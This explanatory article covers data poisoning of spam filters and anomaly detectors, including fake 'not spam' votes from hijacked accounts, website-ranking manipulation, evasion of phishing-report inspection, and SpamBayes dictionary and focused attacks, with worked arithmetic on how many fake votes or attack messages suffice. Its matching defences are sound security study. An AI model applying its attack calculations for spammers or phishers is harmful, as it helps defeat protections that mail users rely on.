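# Poisoning security classifiers and anomaly detectors with false reports and floods of data

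## How detectors learn from reports and behaviour

Security software sorts items into harmful and harmless. Spam filters do this with mail, malware detectors with files, blocklists with addresses and websites, intrusion detectors with network traffic, and newer filters with the prompts that people send to language models. Many of these systems learn their rules from data, and they keep learning after release because attacks keep changing. Much of the new data comes from outsiders, who report messages or generate the traffic from which a system learns what is normal. Data poisoning means supplying some of that data to change what the system learns.

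A classifier is a program that assigns each item to one of a fixed set of classes. In security there are usually two, malicious and harmless, and a malicious verdict counts as a "positive", as in a medical test. The program gets its rules from training examples, each with a label that records the example's class. Training is a search for the rule that best fits the labels. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, give the common form of that search, which is to choose the function f that minimises

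Σ loss(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

Here x is an example and y its label (1 for malicious, 0 for harmless). The loss measures how badly the verdict f(x) misses the label, ρ(f) is a penalty on complicated rules, and λ sets the size of that penalty. The formula uses the label somebody recorded, which may differ from whether the message really was spam. Barreno and colleagues assume for their analysis that the learner can get true labels by sorting examples by hand or by watching what they do on a test machine, but a mail service with 2.5 billion users cannot do that for most of its messages.

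An anomaly detector learns a baseline, a model of normal behaviour, and flags whatever falls far enough outside it, so it needs no examples of attacks. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, described a case from Google Cloud in *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018). When the price of bitcoin passed $10,000 in late 2017, people began mining cryptocurrency on Google's machines with stolen credit cards and hijacked accounts. Nobody at Google had anticipated the scale, but a machine that starts mining uses its resources very differently from an ordinary one, and a detector already in place picked up the change. The drawback of this approach is that the baseline comes from observed activity, so anyone who can generate activity can slightly shift what counts as normal.

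### What the two errors cost

A false positive is a harmless item judged malicious, and a false negative is a malicious item judged harmless. Which is worse depends on the product. Bursztein explained in *In-depth analysis of the lessons we learned while protecting gmail users* (2016) that Gmail's designers considered losing a good message worse than letting spam through, because people rarely look in the spam folder but can remove a stray spam message with a swipe. For login checks, Google was more willing to accept false positives, since an extra identity check harms the real owner far less than a break-in.

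Reducing a detector's false positives tends to increase its false negatives, and vice versa. Bursztein (2018), in *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks*, illustrates this with invented numbers. Cutting one error rate from 0.3% to 0.2% might raise the other from 0.3% to 0.42%, and cutting it to 0.1% might raise the other to 2%. An operator who moves the threshold in response to a wave of complaints therefore reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

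The same post puts Gmail's real rates at 0.05% for false positives and 0.1% for false negatives. Google had published the same two figures in 2015, but TechRadar's *Google is building the ultimate spam-killing AI* gives the second as the share of mail in an average inbox that is spam, rather than the share of spam that gets through. Google claimed more recently, in *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024), that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. If nine in ten arriving messages were spam, a filter that stopped exactly 99.9% of the spam would still leave an inbox that was about 0.9% spam.

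An older Google page, *So much time, so little spam*, defines false positives as the share of good mail that users reported as "Not spam". This count misses good mail that was marked as spam but that nobody looked for. It would also rise if spammers clicked "Not spam" on their own mail, so user reports can distort both the filter and the operator's measurement of it.

### Once round the loop

Detectors need constant retraining because attacks keep changing. On a given day in 2018, 97% of the malicious attachments that Gmail blocked differed from those it had blocked the day before, according to *Challenges faced while training an AI to combat abuse*, another post in Bursztein's series. The new ones were variations on recent attacks, so a regularly retrained model could still catch them.

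Anyone can send a message, so the message is the first point where an outsider can influence what a detector learns. The sender chooses its words, links and attachments, and how many copies to send.

The model then scores the message and files it in the inbox or the spam folder. No outsider can set this score, but the verdict can affect how later mail is treated. *The War Against Spam*, an account from about 2007 by the Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes running counts of spam and non-spam for each sending domain and network address. The counts included both the filter's own verdicts and users' clicks, and were used to calculate a reputation score. Gmail sent mail from senders with very low reputation scores straight to spam. A spammer whose message got past the filter could thus gain a little reputation for the next one, which gave spammers a second, indirect way to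 influence the filter.

The recipient can then correct the filter's decision. Clicking "Report spam" moves the message to the spam folder and gives Google a copy, which the company may analyse, according to Google's *Report spam in Gmail*. Clicking "Not spam" moves a message back out. Kumaran (2022), in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, calls this feedback "key to this filtering process" and adds that the filters "learn from user actions". The filters also use the sender's network address, domain and authentication. Behaviour short of a report may matter too, since Google now warns bulk senders when recipients indicate that they did not open or interact with the mail, according to Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards*. This third entry point is open to the most people, because it requires only an account. Taylor and colleagues had already described spammers who created thousands of accounts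 and passed the CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep programs out, to human solvers.

The operator then has to turn reports and behaviour into labels. Users correct only the filter's mistakes, so the operator has to guess the labels of everything else, and the obvious guess is that unreported mail in an inbox is harmless. If a new spam campaign reaches 10,000 inboxes and 40% of the recipients report it, this guess labels 6,000 copies as harmless in the training data, against 4,000 as malicious. Taylor and colleagues cite reporting rates below 50% as a reason why good training data is hard to get, and they used unspecified heuristics to reduce the problem. The problem arises without an attacker, but an attacker with many accounts can make it worse by clicking "Not spam", or just by receiving the campaign and never reporting it.

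Google's public accounts do not state how much weight a single user report carries, but they suggest that Gmail does not automatically treat a report as a label. Wen describes a language model, trained on phishing, malware and spam, that reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than Gmail's systems did before. Google still asks users to mark missed spam so that Gmail can catch similar messages, according to *Gmail spam and authentication*, a page updated in June 2026.

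Google publishes limits for one part of this loop. In its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, it tells bulk senders, those who send roughly 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts, to keep their user-reported spam rate below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. Delivery gradually worsens as the rate rises. For 5,000 counted messages, those limits equal five and fifteen reports. The rate covers only mail that reached the inboxes of what Google calls "engaged" recipients, so people who never received the mail should not be able to change it.

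Once Gmail sends most of a sender's mail to spam, few recipients have a copy in their inbox to report, so the reported spam rate can drop to zero while the sender's reputation stays poor. The model's past verdicts therefore help decide which labels it receives next. A mistake can prevent the reports that would correct it, whether or not an attacker caused the mistake.

Finally, the operator retrains the model and the loop starts again. According to Google's older page, a new kind of spam is often blocked within "a matter of minutes". This speed helps users, but it also shortens the wait for anyone who has planted data. Poisoning can still fail if the timing is wrong. Barreno and colleagues point out that a spammer who wants to prepare a filter for a campaign has to make sure it retrains on the planted messages before the campaign begins.

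### Poisoning and evasion

Poisoning changes the model. Evasion changes the item and leaves the model alone.

Bursztein describes a case of evasion in Gmail. When the same multipart attachment appeared several times in one email, Gmail displayed only the last copy. A spammer exploited this by adding an invisible first part filled with the names of reputable domains. The spammer had found a message that Gmail's rules misclassified, and the rules themselves did not change.

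Barreno and colleagues illustrate poisoning with a hypothetical spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends harmless messages reading "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both messages use the same nine distinct words, so a filter that checks only which words occur, and that trains on the harmless version as legitimate mail, will tend to pass the pitch. The trick works less well for spam that needs a word like "Viagra", which already counts heavily against a message. When it works, the effect continues after the planted messages stop, because the model applies what it learned from them to any similar mail.

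How much data does a poisoner need? The usual measure is the poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker supplied. Barreno and colleagues cite a theorem that Kearns and Li proved in 1993. If a learner must keep its error rate at or below ε, an attacker with full control of a fraction β of the training examples can in general prevent this once

β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

For a target error of 1%, that works out at a poisoning rate of just under 1%, and for a target of 0.1%, just under 0.1%. The more accurate a detector has to be, the less poison it is guaranteed to tolerate. This is a worst-case result within one formal model of learning, and not every real system fits that model. It also concerns only the overall error rate, so a filter can meet its target and still misclassify the one important message an attacker wants blocked.

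### Three axes

Barreno and colleagues classify attacks on learning systems by influence, kind of harm and specificity. Influence separates causative attacks, which poison the training data, from exploratory attacks, such as evasion, which leave training alone and work on the existing model. The kind of harm separates integrity attacks, which get malicious items through as false negatives, from availability attacks, which deny people normal use of the system, usually through false positives. Specificity separates targeted attacks, which concern a particular item or victim, from indiscriminate attacks, which concern a broad class of them. Together, these distinctions give eight classes of attack, with examples of each in email.

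| | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, integrity | Train the filter to pass one planned spam | Train it to pass any one of many variants of a spam |
| Causative, availability | Train the filter to block one particular message | Train it to block ordinary mail in general |
| Exploratory, integrity | Disguise one chosen spam | Alter many spams and see which get through |
| Exploratory, availability | Forge one person's address on spam, so that bounces and angry replies bury the inbox | Do the same to inboxes across an organisation |

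The bottom row fits least well because the bounces and replies are real mail, so the filter need not make any mistake. Barreno and colleagues found few attacks of this class on the learning parts of systems. They suspect that an attacker who wants to deny service but cannot influence the training data has easier options.

The scheme has held up well, but its terms are not always defined the same way. The US standards agency NIST published its own taxonomy in 2025, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), which keeps poisoning and evasion as classes of attack and adds attacks on privacy. Slides by Vassilev on NIST's taxonomy define an integrity violation as causing incorrect output, and an availability breakdown as disrupting access to the model. By these definitions, tricking a filter into blocking one harmless message seems to be an integrity violation, whereas Barreno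 and colleagues would class it as an attack on availability.

### Two senses of "fake positive"

"Fake positive signal" is a more confusing term because it has two opposite meanings. In ordinary speech, a positive signal is a favourable one, such as a five-star review or a click on "Not spam", so a fake one makes malicious items look harmless. In detection, a positive is a verdict that an item is malicious, so a fake one makes harmless items look malicious.

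Specialists also switch between the senses. In the post on handling mistakes, Bursztein uses "false positive" for an account-recovery check that lets a hacker in, and later for a legitimate email that lands in the spam folder. Both uses make sense, because the recovery check is meant to identify the rightful owner and the spam filter is meant to identify spam.

It is safer to name a report by what it claims. A fake benign report is a report or behavioural signal that marks a malicious item as harmless, which pushes the model towards false negatives. Bursztein uses "model skewing" for poisoning that moves the learned boundary in the attacker's favour. The main example is spammer groups reporting their own mail to Gmail as not spam. A fake malicious report marks a harmless item as malicious, which pushes the model towards false positives. Bursztein calls this "feedback weaponization" and lists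 hurting a competitor and taking revenge among its motives.

An attacker can poison a filter without any false reports by sending real spam padded with words common in ordinary mail, as Barreno and colleagues did in tests on the SpamBayes filter. The label "spam" is correct, but the filter still learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam.

One kind of data flood targets an anomaly detector's baseline, its model of normal activity. The attacker adds chaff (meaningless traffic or events) until the baseline is broad enough to include a real attack. Mail providers find it hard to define a normal volume. Bursztein wrote in 2016 that seeing 40 times more attacks than on the previous day was "not uncommon at all".

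The other is an alarm flood, in which the attacker sets off so many alerts that the real ones go unreviewed. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, calls this *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, where "chaff" refers to alerts in the queue rather than data that shifts the baseline. The attack wastes analysts' time but leaves the model unchanged unless the operator trains it on their hurried verdicts.

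## Reporting malicious items as harmless

Yahoo used clicks on "not spam" to stop blocking both the sender of the message and similar messages. Mark Risher, then Yahoo's anti-spam chief, told an interviewer that such a click sends "a powerful signal to our systems that we've made a mistake". Microsoft's *A bit more on the spam chief interview*, an undated post whose author worked on Microsoft's filtering service, quotes the exchange. Most of the messages that the Microsoft service's customers submitted as wrongly blocked were spam, so analysts read them before changing any rules.

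Some of those mistaken reports were probably honest. Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues (2009), most of whom worked at Yahoo's research arm, point out in *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* that people differ a good deal over what counts as spam. They also attribute bad labels to spammers, who can open many free mail accounts and use them to mark their own mail as harmless.

### What a vote is worth

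Suppose a service counts the votes on each sender and blocks the sender's mail while the share of "spam" votes is at least 0.8. A sender with 900 "spam" votes and 100 "not spam" votes has a share of 0.9, so the service blocks the mail. If the sender now adds k fake "not spam" votes, the share becomes

900 / (1,000 + k)

With 125 fake votes, the share of complaints is exactly 0.8 and the mail stays blocked. The 126th lowers the share to 900/1,126, or about 0.799, and the mail goes through again, even though the 900 people who complained outnumber the fake voters by about seven to one.

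For any sender with S "spam" votes and H "not spam" votes, and a blocking threshold t, the attacker needs

k > S(1 − t)/t − H

At a threshold of 0.8, each "not spam" vote cancels four "spam" votes. The same sender would need 801 fake votes if the service blocked mail at a share of 0.5, but only one at 0.9. A high threshold protects honest senders from a handful of complaints, but it also reduces the number of fake votes a spammer needs. Gmail's designers, who would rather let some spam through than lose good mail, face this trade-off too, although Google has not published a formula of this kind.

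An attacker needs fewer fake votes when an address has few real ones. If a new sending address has nine "spam" votes and one "not spam" vote, two fake "not spam" votes are enough to bring its share of "spam" votes below 0.8.

Only someone who received a message can vote on it, so the spammer has to include the voting accounts among the recipients. The spammer also has to keep offsetting new honest votes. If nine in ten honest voters continue to call the mail spam, staying unblocked takes about one fake vote for every eight honest ones. Escaping a block may take less effort than avoiding the next one, because few people look in the spam folder and vote against the fake accounts while the block is in force.

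Votes can also become training labels, in which case they change how the filter treats certain words, whoever sends them. Attenberg and colleagues designed a filter to limit the damage. It gives each word a shared weight, which applies to everybody's mail, and a personal weight for each user, and it adds the two to reach a verdict. If one user likes mail about Viagra and everyone else reports it, the personal weight can absorb the exception while the shared weight still counts the word as a sign of spam. (The "hashing trick" of the title squeezes all these weights into a table of fixed size, at the price of some collisions between words.)

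To test the design, Attenberg and colleagues used a public set of 75,419 emails and made 20% or 40% of the users label their mail at random. Both the ordinary filter and the personalised one got worse, but the personalised one did clearly better when its table was large enough. The researchers considered random labels a harder test than consistently hostile ones, because a personal filter can learn to reverse the labels of a user who is always wrong.

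That reasoning covers the hostile user's own mailbox, but the spammer cares about the shared weight. Suppose a new word appears only in one campaign, and k accounts each label one copy harmless before anyone else has voted. If training settles on the weights with the smallest sum of squares that fit those labels, the shared weight takes on k/(k + 1) of the change, which is half with one account and more than 99% with 126. The personal weights protect other users from one eccentric user, but when many accounts agree, the filter learns their label as a general rule.

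Fake approval does not always help malicious items get through. *SocialFilter* (2009) describes a system for pooling reports about spammers through social networks and compares it with an earlier system, Ostra. In one test of Ostra, colluding spammers reported spam as legitimate and legitimate mail as unwanted. Ostra blocked as much spam as before but produced more false positives. The effect of a fake benign report depends on how the system uses reports, and a raw vote share is about the easiest rule for an attacker to exploit.

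### Hijacked accounts that vote

*Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) studied four months of voting data from a large webmail provider and found that spammers were using bots, programs on infected computers, to control large collections of hijacked accounts. The bots sent spam from these accounts and also voted "not spam" on spam that arrived in them. The researchers called this a "vote gaming attack". The false votes mislabeled spam as legitimate, so the network addresses that sent it could keep sending for longer.

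The extra time was valuable because a spammer's supply of addresses is limited. According to Ramachandran (2011), in *Mitigating spam using network-level features*, over 90% of all spam at the time came from botnets, networks of infected computers under one criminal's control. The same dissertation describes spammers checking public blocklists to learn which of their addresses were already on them. Fake votes helped spammers keep using an address by keeping it off the provider's own blocklist.

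Existing detectors missed these accounts. Ramachandran and colleagues compared their method with clustering methods built to catch bots that send spam from webmail accounts. *BotGraph*, by Zhao, Xie and colleagues, describes a well-known detector of this general type and applies it to two months of logs from Hotmail, Microsoft's mail service, covering more than 500 million users. The detector's first stage looks for a sudden jump in the number of accounts opened from one network address, and this stage alone caught over 20 million accounts. A hijacked account would pass this stage because a real person opened it in the normal way.

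The second stage of BotGraph looks for accounts that share infrastructure. A spammer with many accounts and a limited number of infected computers has to log in to the same account from several machines, and to several accounts from the same machine. BotGraph links two accounts when they have logged in from at least two of the same networks. It counts all shared addresses within one operator's network as one, so two accounts are not linked merely because their users have the same internet provider.

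A result from the theory of random graphs explains why this separates bots from people. Take n accounts and link each pair with probability p, so that an account has on average

d = n × p

links. If d is below 1, the graph almost certainly breaks up into tiny groups, the largest of them no bigger than about the logarithm of n. If d is above 1, one giant group appears that contains a fixed share of all the accounts. With 10,000 accounts and d = 2, the giant group holds about 80% of them. Ordinary users rarely share several networks, so they stay well below the transition. In Hotmail's logs, normal users seldom formed groups of more than 100, while accounts under a botnet's control clumped together.

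BotGraph then discards groups of accounts whose sending patterns look normal. Normal users send a few messages a day, of varying sizes, while bots send many of nearly the same size because they fill in a template. With this check, Zhao and colleagues found over 26 million bot accounts at a false positive rate of 0.44%. But an account that mainly votes and sends little or no mail provides almost no data for this check, so BotGraph would probably discard a group of such accounts as ordinary users.

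Fake votes can expose the accounts that cast them, because those accounts vote for many of the same senders. Suppose a spammer has 1,000 hijacked accounts and 500 addresses that each need 126 fake votes, like the sender in the earlier example. Rescuing all 500 addresses takes 63,000 votes, or 63 per account. If each account picks its 63 addresses at random, any two accounts will have about eight in common (63 × 63 / 500). Two ordinary users who each rescue five messages, from among a million possible senders, will almost never have a sender in common. Real users overlap somewhat more than this because they share some popular newsletters, but a group of accounts that all approve the same obscure addresses is still very odd. Clustering can find such groups even when each account looks normal by itself.

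The spammer could hide by voting only once from each account. That would take 63,000 accounts instead of 1,000.

Ramachandran and colleagues used their own clustering method to detect 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts at a false positive rate of 0.17%. They describe this as nearly ten times more effective than existing clustering methods. The accounts are only potentially compromised because only an account's owner can say for certain whether somebody else has been using it. The meaning of the error rate also depends on its denominator. If 0.17% of the flagged accounts were innocent, the method wrongly flagged about 1,900 accounts. If it flagged 0.17% of all innocent accounts, a provider with 100 million honest users would wrongly flag 170,000 of them. Wrongly flagging 1,900 accounts would hardly trouble a provider that only ignored their votes, but wrongly flagging 170,000 would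 be a serious problem for one that locked them.

Later work removed the dependence on sending habits. *EvilCohort* (Stringhini, Mourlanne and colleagues, 2015) groups accounts using only a record of which network address accessed which account. It can therefore find accounts that a botnet controls but that never post anything malicious, which could include accounts used only for voting. On the webmail service, however, the researchers tested it on accounts that sent mail, so they did not measure how well it finds accounts that only vote.

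Data from Stringhini and colleagues also show why a detector has to look at groups of accounts. In one day's traffic from 21 million webmail accounts, a rule that flagged every account accessed from two or more addresses would have been wrong 77% of the time, since many people read their mail on both a phone and a computer. With a threshold of ten addresses, 32% of the flags would still have been wrong. Looking for sets of accounts that share many addresses nearly eliminated the errors, and over five months they found more than a million malicious accounts across five services.

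A criminal who knows about this method can evade it by giving each account its own infected computer. But then a computer becomes useless when the provider shuts down its account, and an account can't be used while its computer is offline. As with votes, evading detection means giving up the reuse that made the operation cheap.

Once the provider finds a fake account, it can close it, but a hijacked account has an owner who wants it back, and Stringhini and colleagues note that password resets are expensive. Until the password is reset, the account may produce both honest votes from its owner and fake votes from the bot.

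### The attempts on Gmail

Bursztein wrote in a May 2018 post that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting "massive amounts" of spam as not spam. A chart in the post shows at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

This is good evidence that the attack happens, because it comes from inside Google and describes several attempts within a few months. It is much weaker evidence that the attack works. Bursztein calls the incidents attempts and does not say whether any of them changed the filter, whether more spam reached inboxes afterwards, how many accounts or reports each one involved, or how Google identified the reports as hostile.

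Gmail's published error rates cannot show whether a particular spam campaign succeeded, because they are averages over all of Gmail's mail. A million extra messages that got past the filter in an afternoon would barely change them. The count of four attacks is also biased, because it includes only those that Google noticed. A group that spread its votes thinly enough to pass for ordinary users would not have appeared on the chart.

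Bursztein recommends limiting how much any one user or network address can contribute to the training data. Such caps raise an attacker's costs by requiring more accounts and addresses, but they do not stop an attacker who can afford enough of them. According to the same post, rate limits on accounts and addresses, now common across the industry, helped create busy black markets in both. In the worked example, a cap of one vote per account would not hinder a spammer with 126 accounts.

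A provider also can't safely assume that whoever benefits from fake approval arranged it. Bursztein's team saw "countless cases" in which attackers boosted legitimate content, either to cover their tracks or to get its innocent owner penalised. A spammer's accounts could likewise cast some of their "not spam" votes for respectable senders, which would make their voting record look more ordinary. If the provider punished every sender those accounts had approved, it would punish innocent senders.

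### Approval without a report

An attacker does not always need a report button to make a malicious site look harmless. Many security systems treat popularity as a sign that a website is safe, reasonably, since a site with millions of visitors is unlikely to be a new phishing page. Researchers also use popular sites as harmless training examples. *TRANCO* (Le Pochat, Van Goethem and colleagues, 2019) quotes a typical line from an earlier study: "We collected the benign pages from the Alexa top 20K websites". Alexa was Amazon's ranking of popular sites, which has since closed. In a setting like this, each visit counts as evidence that a site is harmless, and the visitor does not need an account.

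In *Tranco*, Le Pochat and colleagues showed that an outsider could easily alter a site's place in all four of the main website rankings of the time. For Alexa, a single web request could be enough. They warned that attackers could use this to insert malicious domains into whitelists, the lists of sites that a security product lets through without further checks. In *Getting Under Alexa's Umbrella*, Rweyemamu, Lauinger and colleagues also got into two rankings "with very little effort".

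A single request can matter in a ranking of the whole web because rankings measure only a sample of traffic, and traffic falls off steeply below the famous sites. If the top site has a million measured visits and visits are inversely proportional to rank, the site in 20,000th place has 50 visits, the one in 500,000th place has two, and the one in millionth place has one. With these figures, which are invented but not unreasonable, two fake visits would lift an unknown domain past half a million others. Getting into the top 20,000 would take 50 visits, which is harder but still feasible. A system that trusts only the top few hundred sites is much safer than one that trusts the top million, but it has far fewer harmless examples to learn from.

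Once a malicious site is on the list, the damage depends on how the list is used. If a product uses it as a whitelist, the product lets the site through immediately, regardless of how the classifier would have labelled it. If the list supplies training examples, the site is one mislabelled example among thousands and may change the classifier very little by itself. An attacker who wants to shift the classifier has to insert many sites that share the features of a planned attack.

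Programs acquire reputations as well. A security product may trust a file because many computers have run it without trouble, or because it has been around for a while. In 2024, Elastic Security Labs, the research group of a security software company, examined this idea in Smart App Control, a Windows 11 feature that blocks untrusted programs. In one method the group described, an attacker releases a program that does nothing harmful at first, waits for it to earn a good reputation, and later uses it in an attack. The program's early behaviour serves as a false report that it is harmless. In another method, the attacker runs malicious code through someone else's program that already has a good reputation. This second method is evasion, because the program's reputation was accurate and the attacker did nothing to change it.

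More recent work shows that even an honest report can end in a false "harmless" verdict. When a user reports a phishing email, the mail service may examine the message automatically. Email tracking lets marketers learn when and where someone opens a message, often through an invisible image. Chand, Nikiforakis and Vadrevu (2025), in *Doubly Dangerous*, used it to profile the systems that inspect reported mail and then to evade them. A sender who can recognise an inspecting system can show it a harmless page and show victims the phishing page.

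The reporting systems of all the major email services that the researchers tested were vulnerable, which affected more than two billion users. The attack uses no fake reporters, and it leaves the model unchanged if the service uses the inspection only to decide what to do with that one message. If the service also trains on the result, the inspection produces a wrong label that looks unusually reliable, because both a user's suspicion and an automatic check seem to support it. Clustering the voters would not help, since the person who reported the message was telling the truth. After Chand and colleagues disclosed the vulnerability, providers changed their systems, and the researchers received a reward.

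## Training a spam filter to reject legitimate mail

Real spam padded with ordinary words can poison a filter without any false reports. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) trained SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads, on such messages and measured how much legitimate mail it then rejected.

A spammer might train a filter to reject all sorts of legitimate mail, hoping that people who keep losing good mail will switch the filter off and see the advertisements again. A company bidding for a contract might want the filter to misclassify only one message, sending a rival's bid to the customer's spam folder.

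### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes splits each message into tokens, which are mostly words but also include parts of web addresses and headers. It notes whether a token occurs in a message and ignores how often. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, a dissertation that extends the 2008 study, gives the raw score of a token as

P = N_H n_S / (N_H n_S + N_S n_H)

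N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and n_S and n_H are the numbers of each that contain the token. The formula compares the share of spam that contains the token with the share of legitimate mail that does. A score near 1 indicates spam, and a score near 0 indicates legitimate mail.

A word that appears in 20 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 1 of 5,000 spam messages has a raw score of 1/21, or about 0.05. Suppose an attacker sends 101 messages that contain the word, and the filter learns them as spam. The word has then appeared in 102 of 5,101 spam messages, or 2%, against 0.4% of legitimate ones, and its score rises to about 0.83. Twenty attack messages would have been enough to push it just past 0.5.

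SpamBayes then smooths the raw score, because a word that has turned up only once says little about a message. The smoothed score is

q = (s x + n P) / (s + n)

Here n is the number of training messages that contain the token, x is a prior guess (0.5 by default) and s is the strength of that guess (1 by default). A token that appears in one spam message and no other mail has a raw score of 1 but a smoothed score of 0.75. With s at 1, the prior counts for only as much as one message, so 101 attack messages easily outweigh it.

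The same attack affects words very differently, depending on how common they are. These are the smoothed scores for four invented words, in the same inbox of 10,000 messages:

| Messages containing the word before the attack | Score before | Score after 101 attack messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 legitimate, 1,500 spam | 0.375 | 0.386 |
| 20 legitimate, 1 spam | 0.068 | 0.831 |
| 1 legitimate, 0 spam | 0.250 | 0.985 |
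| None | 0.500 | 0.995 |

Poisoned training emails can change a rare word's spam score a lot, while hardly affecting the scores of common words. But each rare word appears in few future messages, so an attacker who wants to block mail in general needs to include a great many of them.

To judge a whole message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its tokens, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them by Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling the results of independent statistical tests:

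S = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln q)

H = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln(1 − q))

I = (S + 1 − H) / 2

F is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution, with two degrees of freedom for each token used. S is close to 0 when the token scores are too low to be a coincidence, and H is close to 0 when they are too high. The final score I ranges from 0 to 1. By default, SpamBayes classifies a message as legitimate if I is at most 0.15, as spam if I is above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between.

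Suppose a filter scores a legitimate message using ten tokens, each with the same history as the word in the second row of the table. Before the attack, the message's score is practically 0. If the attack messages contain five of the ten tokens, the score rises to about 0.27, which is "unsure". If they contain all ten, the score rises to 0.99 and the message goes to spam.

### The dictionary attack

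Each token's score depends only on how often that token has appeared, so an attacker can add more words to a message without weakening the effect of those already in it. Raising a token's score generally raises the score of any message that contains it. In theory, the best attack message contains every token the victim might ever receive. An attacker can't send such a message, but one containing all the words in a dictionary is close enough to do harm.

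Nelson and colleagues tested two word lists: the 98,568-word English dictionary of the Aspell spelling checker, and the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. They also simulated the ideal attack that includes every token. They drew 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection of 92,189 built around the emails of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. They repeatedly trained the filter on nine tenths of these messages and tested it on the rest.

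At a poisoning rate of 1%, or 101 attack messages, the Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson later reran the experiment and got 37% for the Usenet list, 18% for the dictionary and 96% for the ideal attack. These percentages count legitimate mail marked "unsure" as misclassified, on the grounds that a filter helps little if the user still has to search a folder of doubtful mail.

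The Usenet list did more damage than the dictionary because it includes slang and common misspellings. About 26,600 of its words occur in the mail collection, compared with 16,100 of the dictionary's. Even the 25,000 most frequent Usenet words, at 19%, did slightly more damage than the whole dictionary.

In a smaller test with inboxes of about 1,000 messages, Barreno and colleagues separated the "unsure" verdicts from the outright false positives. This is what happened to legitimate mail at a poisoning rate of 1%:

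| Attack | Judged legitimate | Unsure | Judged spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every token | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The poisoned filters also caught more spam. Without an attack, SpamBayes labelled 80% of spam as spam, and after the attacks it labelled 98% to 100%. An operator who measured only missed spam would conclude that the filter had improved.

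The 1% figure greatly understates the attacker's share of the training data, as Nelson and colleagues point out, because each attack message is enormous. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the clean mail combined, and the dictionary attack contained seven times as many, so the attacker supplied almost 90% of the training data measured in tokens. The attack still works because the filter counts messages, but the size of the messages makes it conspicuous.

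An obvious defense is to limit how much a filter can learn from one message. Justin Mason, the creator of the SpamAssassin filter, suggested this on the SpamBayes mailing list within weeks of the paper's publication (Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*). Nelson objects that an attacker can split the dictionary across more messages. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, an attacker would need 505 messages instead of 101 to send the 25,000-word Usenet list 101 times, which raises the poisoning rate from 1% to nearly 5%. This makes the attack harder, but not prohibitively so. The limit also seems to have little downside for the defender, since fewer than 1% of the legitimate messages in the collection were longer than 5,000 tokens. But the collection had lost many of its attachments, and real mail may be longer.

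### The focused attack

An attacker who wants to block one message needs far fewer words. In the contract example, the bidder sends the customer spam containing the names of the rival company, its products and its staff. These words are probably rare in the customer's other mail, so their spam scores rise quickly. Because the attack messages can be of ordinary length, a limit on tokens doesn't stop them.

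Nelson and colleagues picked 20 legitimate messages as targets and simulated an attacker who guesses each word of the target with a fixed probability. The training inbox held 5,000 messages, half of them spam, and the attacker added 300 attack messages. (The paper gives 300 messages as 16% of the original training set, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.) When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified 32% of the targets.

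The attack looked stronger when Nelson repeated it with an inbox of 10,000 messages. Sending 101 attack messages and knowing half of a target's words were enough to get more than 90% of targets misclassified. Nelson had changed the design by fixing the share of known words instead of leaving it to chance, and by using only targets with more than 100 tokens. Nelson considers the new version more accurate. That is probably true for a long bid document, but the results are less informative about a two-line note.

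A poisoned filter may mark a legitimate message as "unsure" instead of spam, and some mail programs leave "unsure" messages in the inbox. In tests on small inboxes by Barreno and colleagues, with a poisoning rate of 1%, 65% of targets became "unsure" and 5% became spam when the attacker guessed 30% of the words. When the attacker guessed 90%, 79% became spam. A bidder with a rough idea of a rival's email would usually get it marked "unsure", while one who had seen the template for the bids could get it marked as spam much more often.

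The attack also slightly lowers the scores of words it leaves out, because each attack message adds to the total number of spam messages and those words then appear in a smaller share of spam. The words in the attack gain much more than the others lose, so the attack still works when the attacker guesses only some of the right words.

### Poisoning with correct labels

The fake votes on Yahoo and Gmail mislabeled mail, so a provider could look for the accounts that cast them. That defense doesn't work here, because the attack messages are unsolicited bulk mail and can carry a normal sales pitch alongside the extra words. A careful person who read every one would correctly label them as spam.

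Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write the body of a message but not choose its headers or label. Anyone who can send email can do this much. If the victim retrains on all incoming mail, the attack messages enter the training data automatically. If the victim labels mail by hand, the attack messages enter it as spam. A victim who retrains only on the filter's mistakes is harder to attack, because the messages must first get past the current filter, but the researchers thought this might be possible too.

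The attacker needs no accounts or votes, because the victim labels the messages. Giving more weight to reliable reporters would not help, since they are the most likely to label the attack messages correctly as spam, and checking the labels would find nothing wrong. The harm arises because the filter treats every word in a correctly labelled spam message as some evidence of spam. A defence has to examine that effect, as the RONI defence does by measuring how each new message changes the filter's accuracy.

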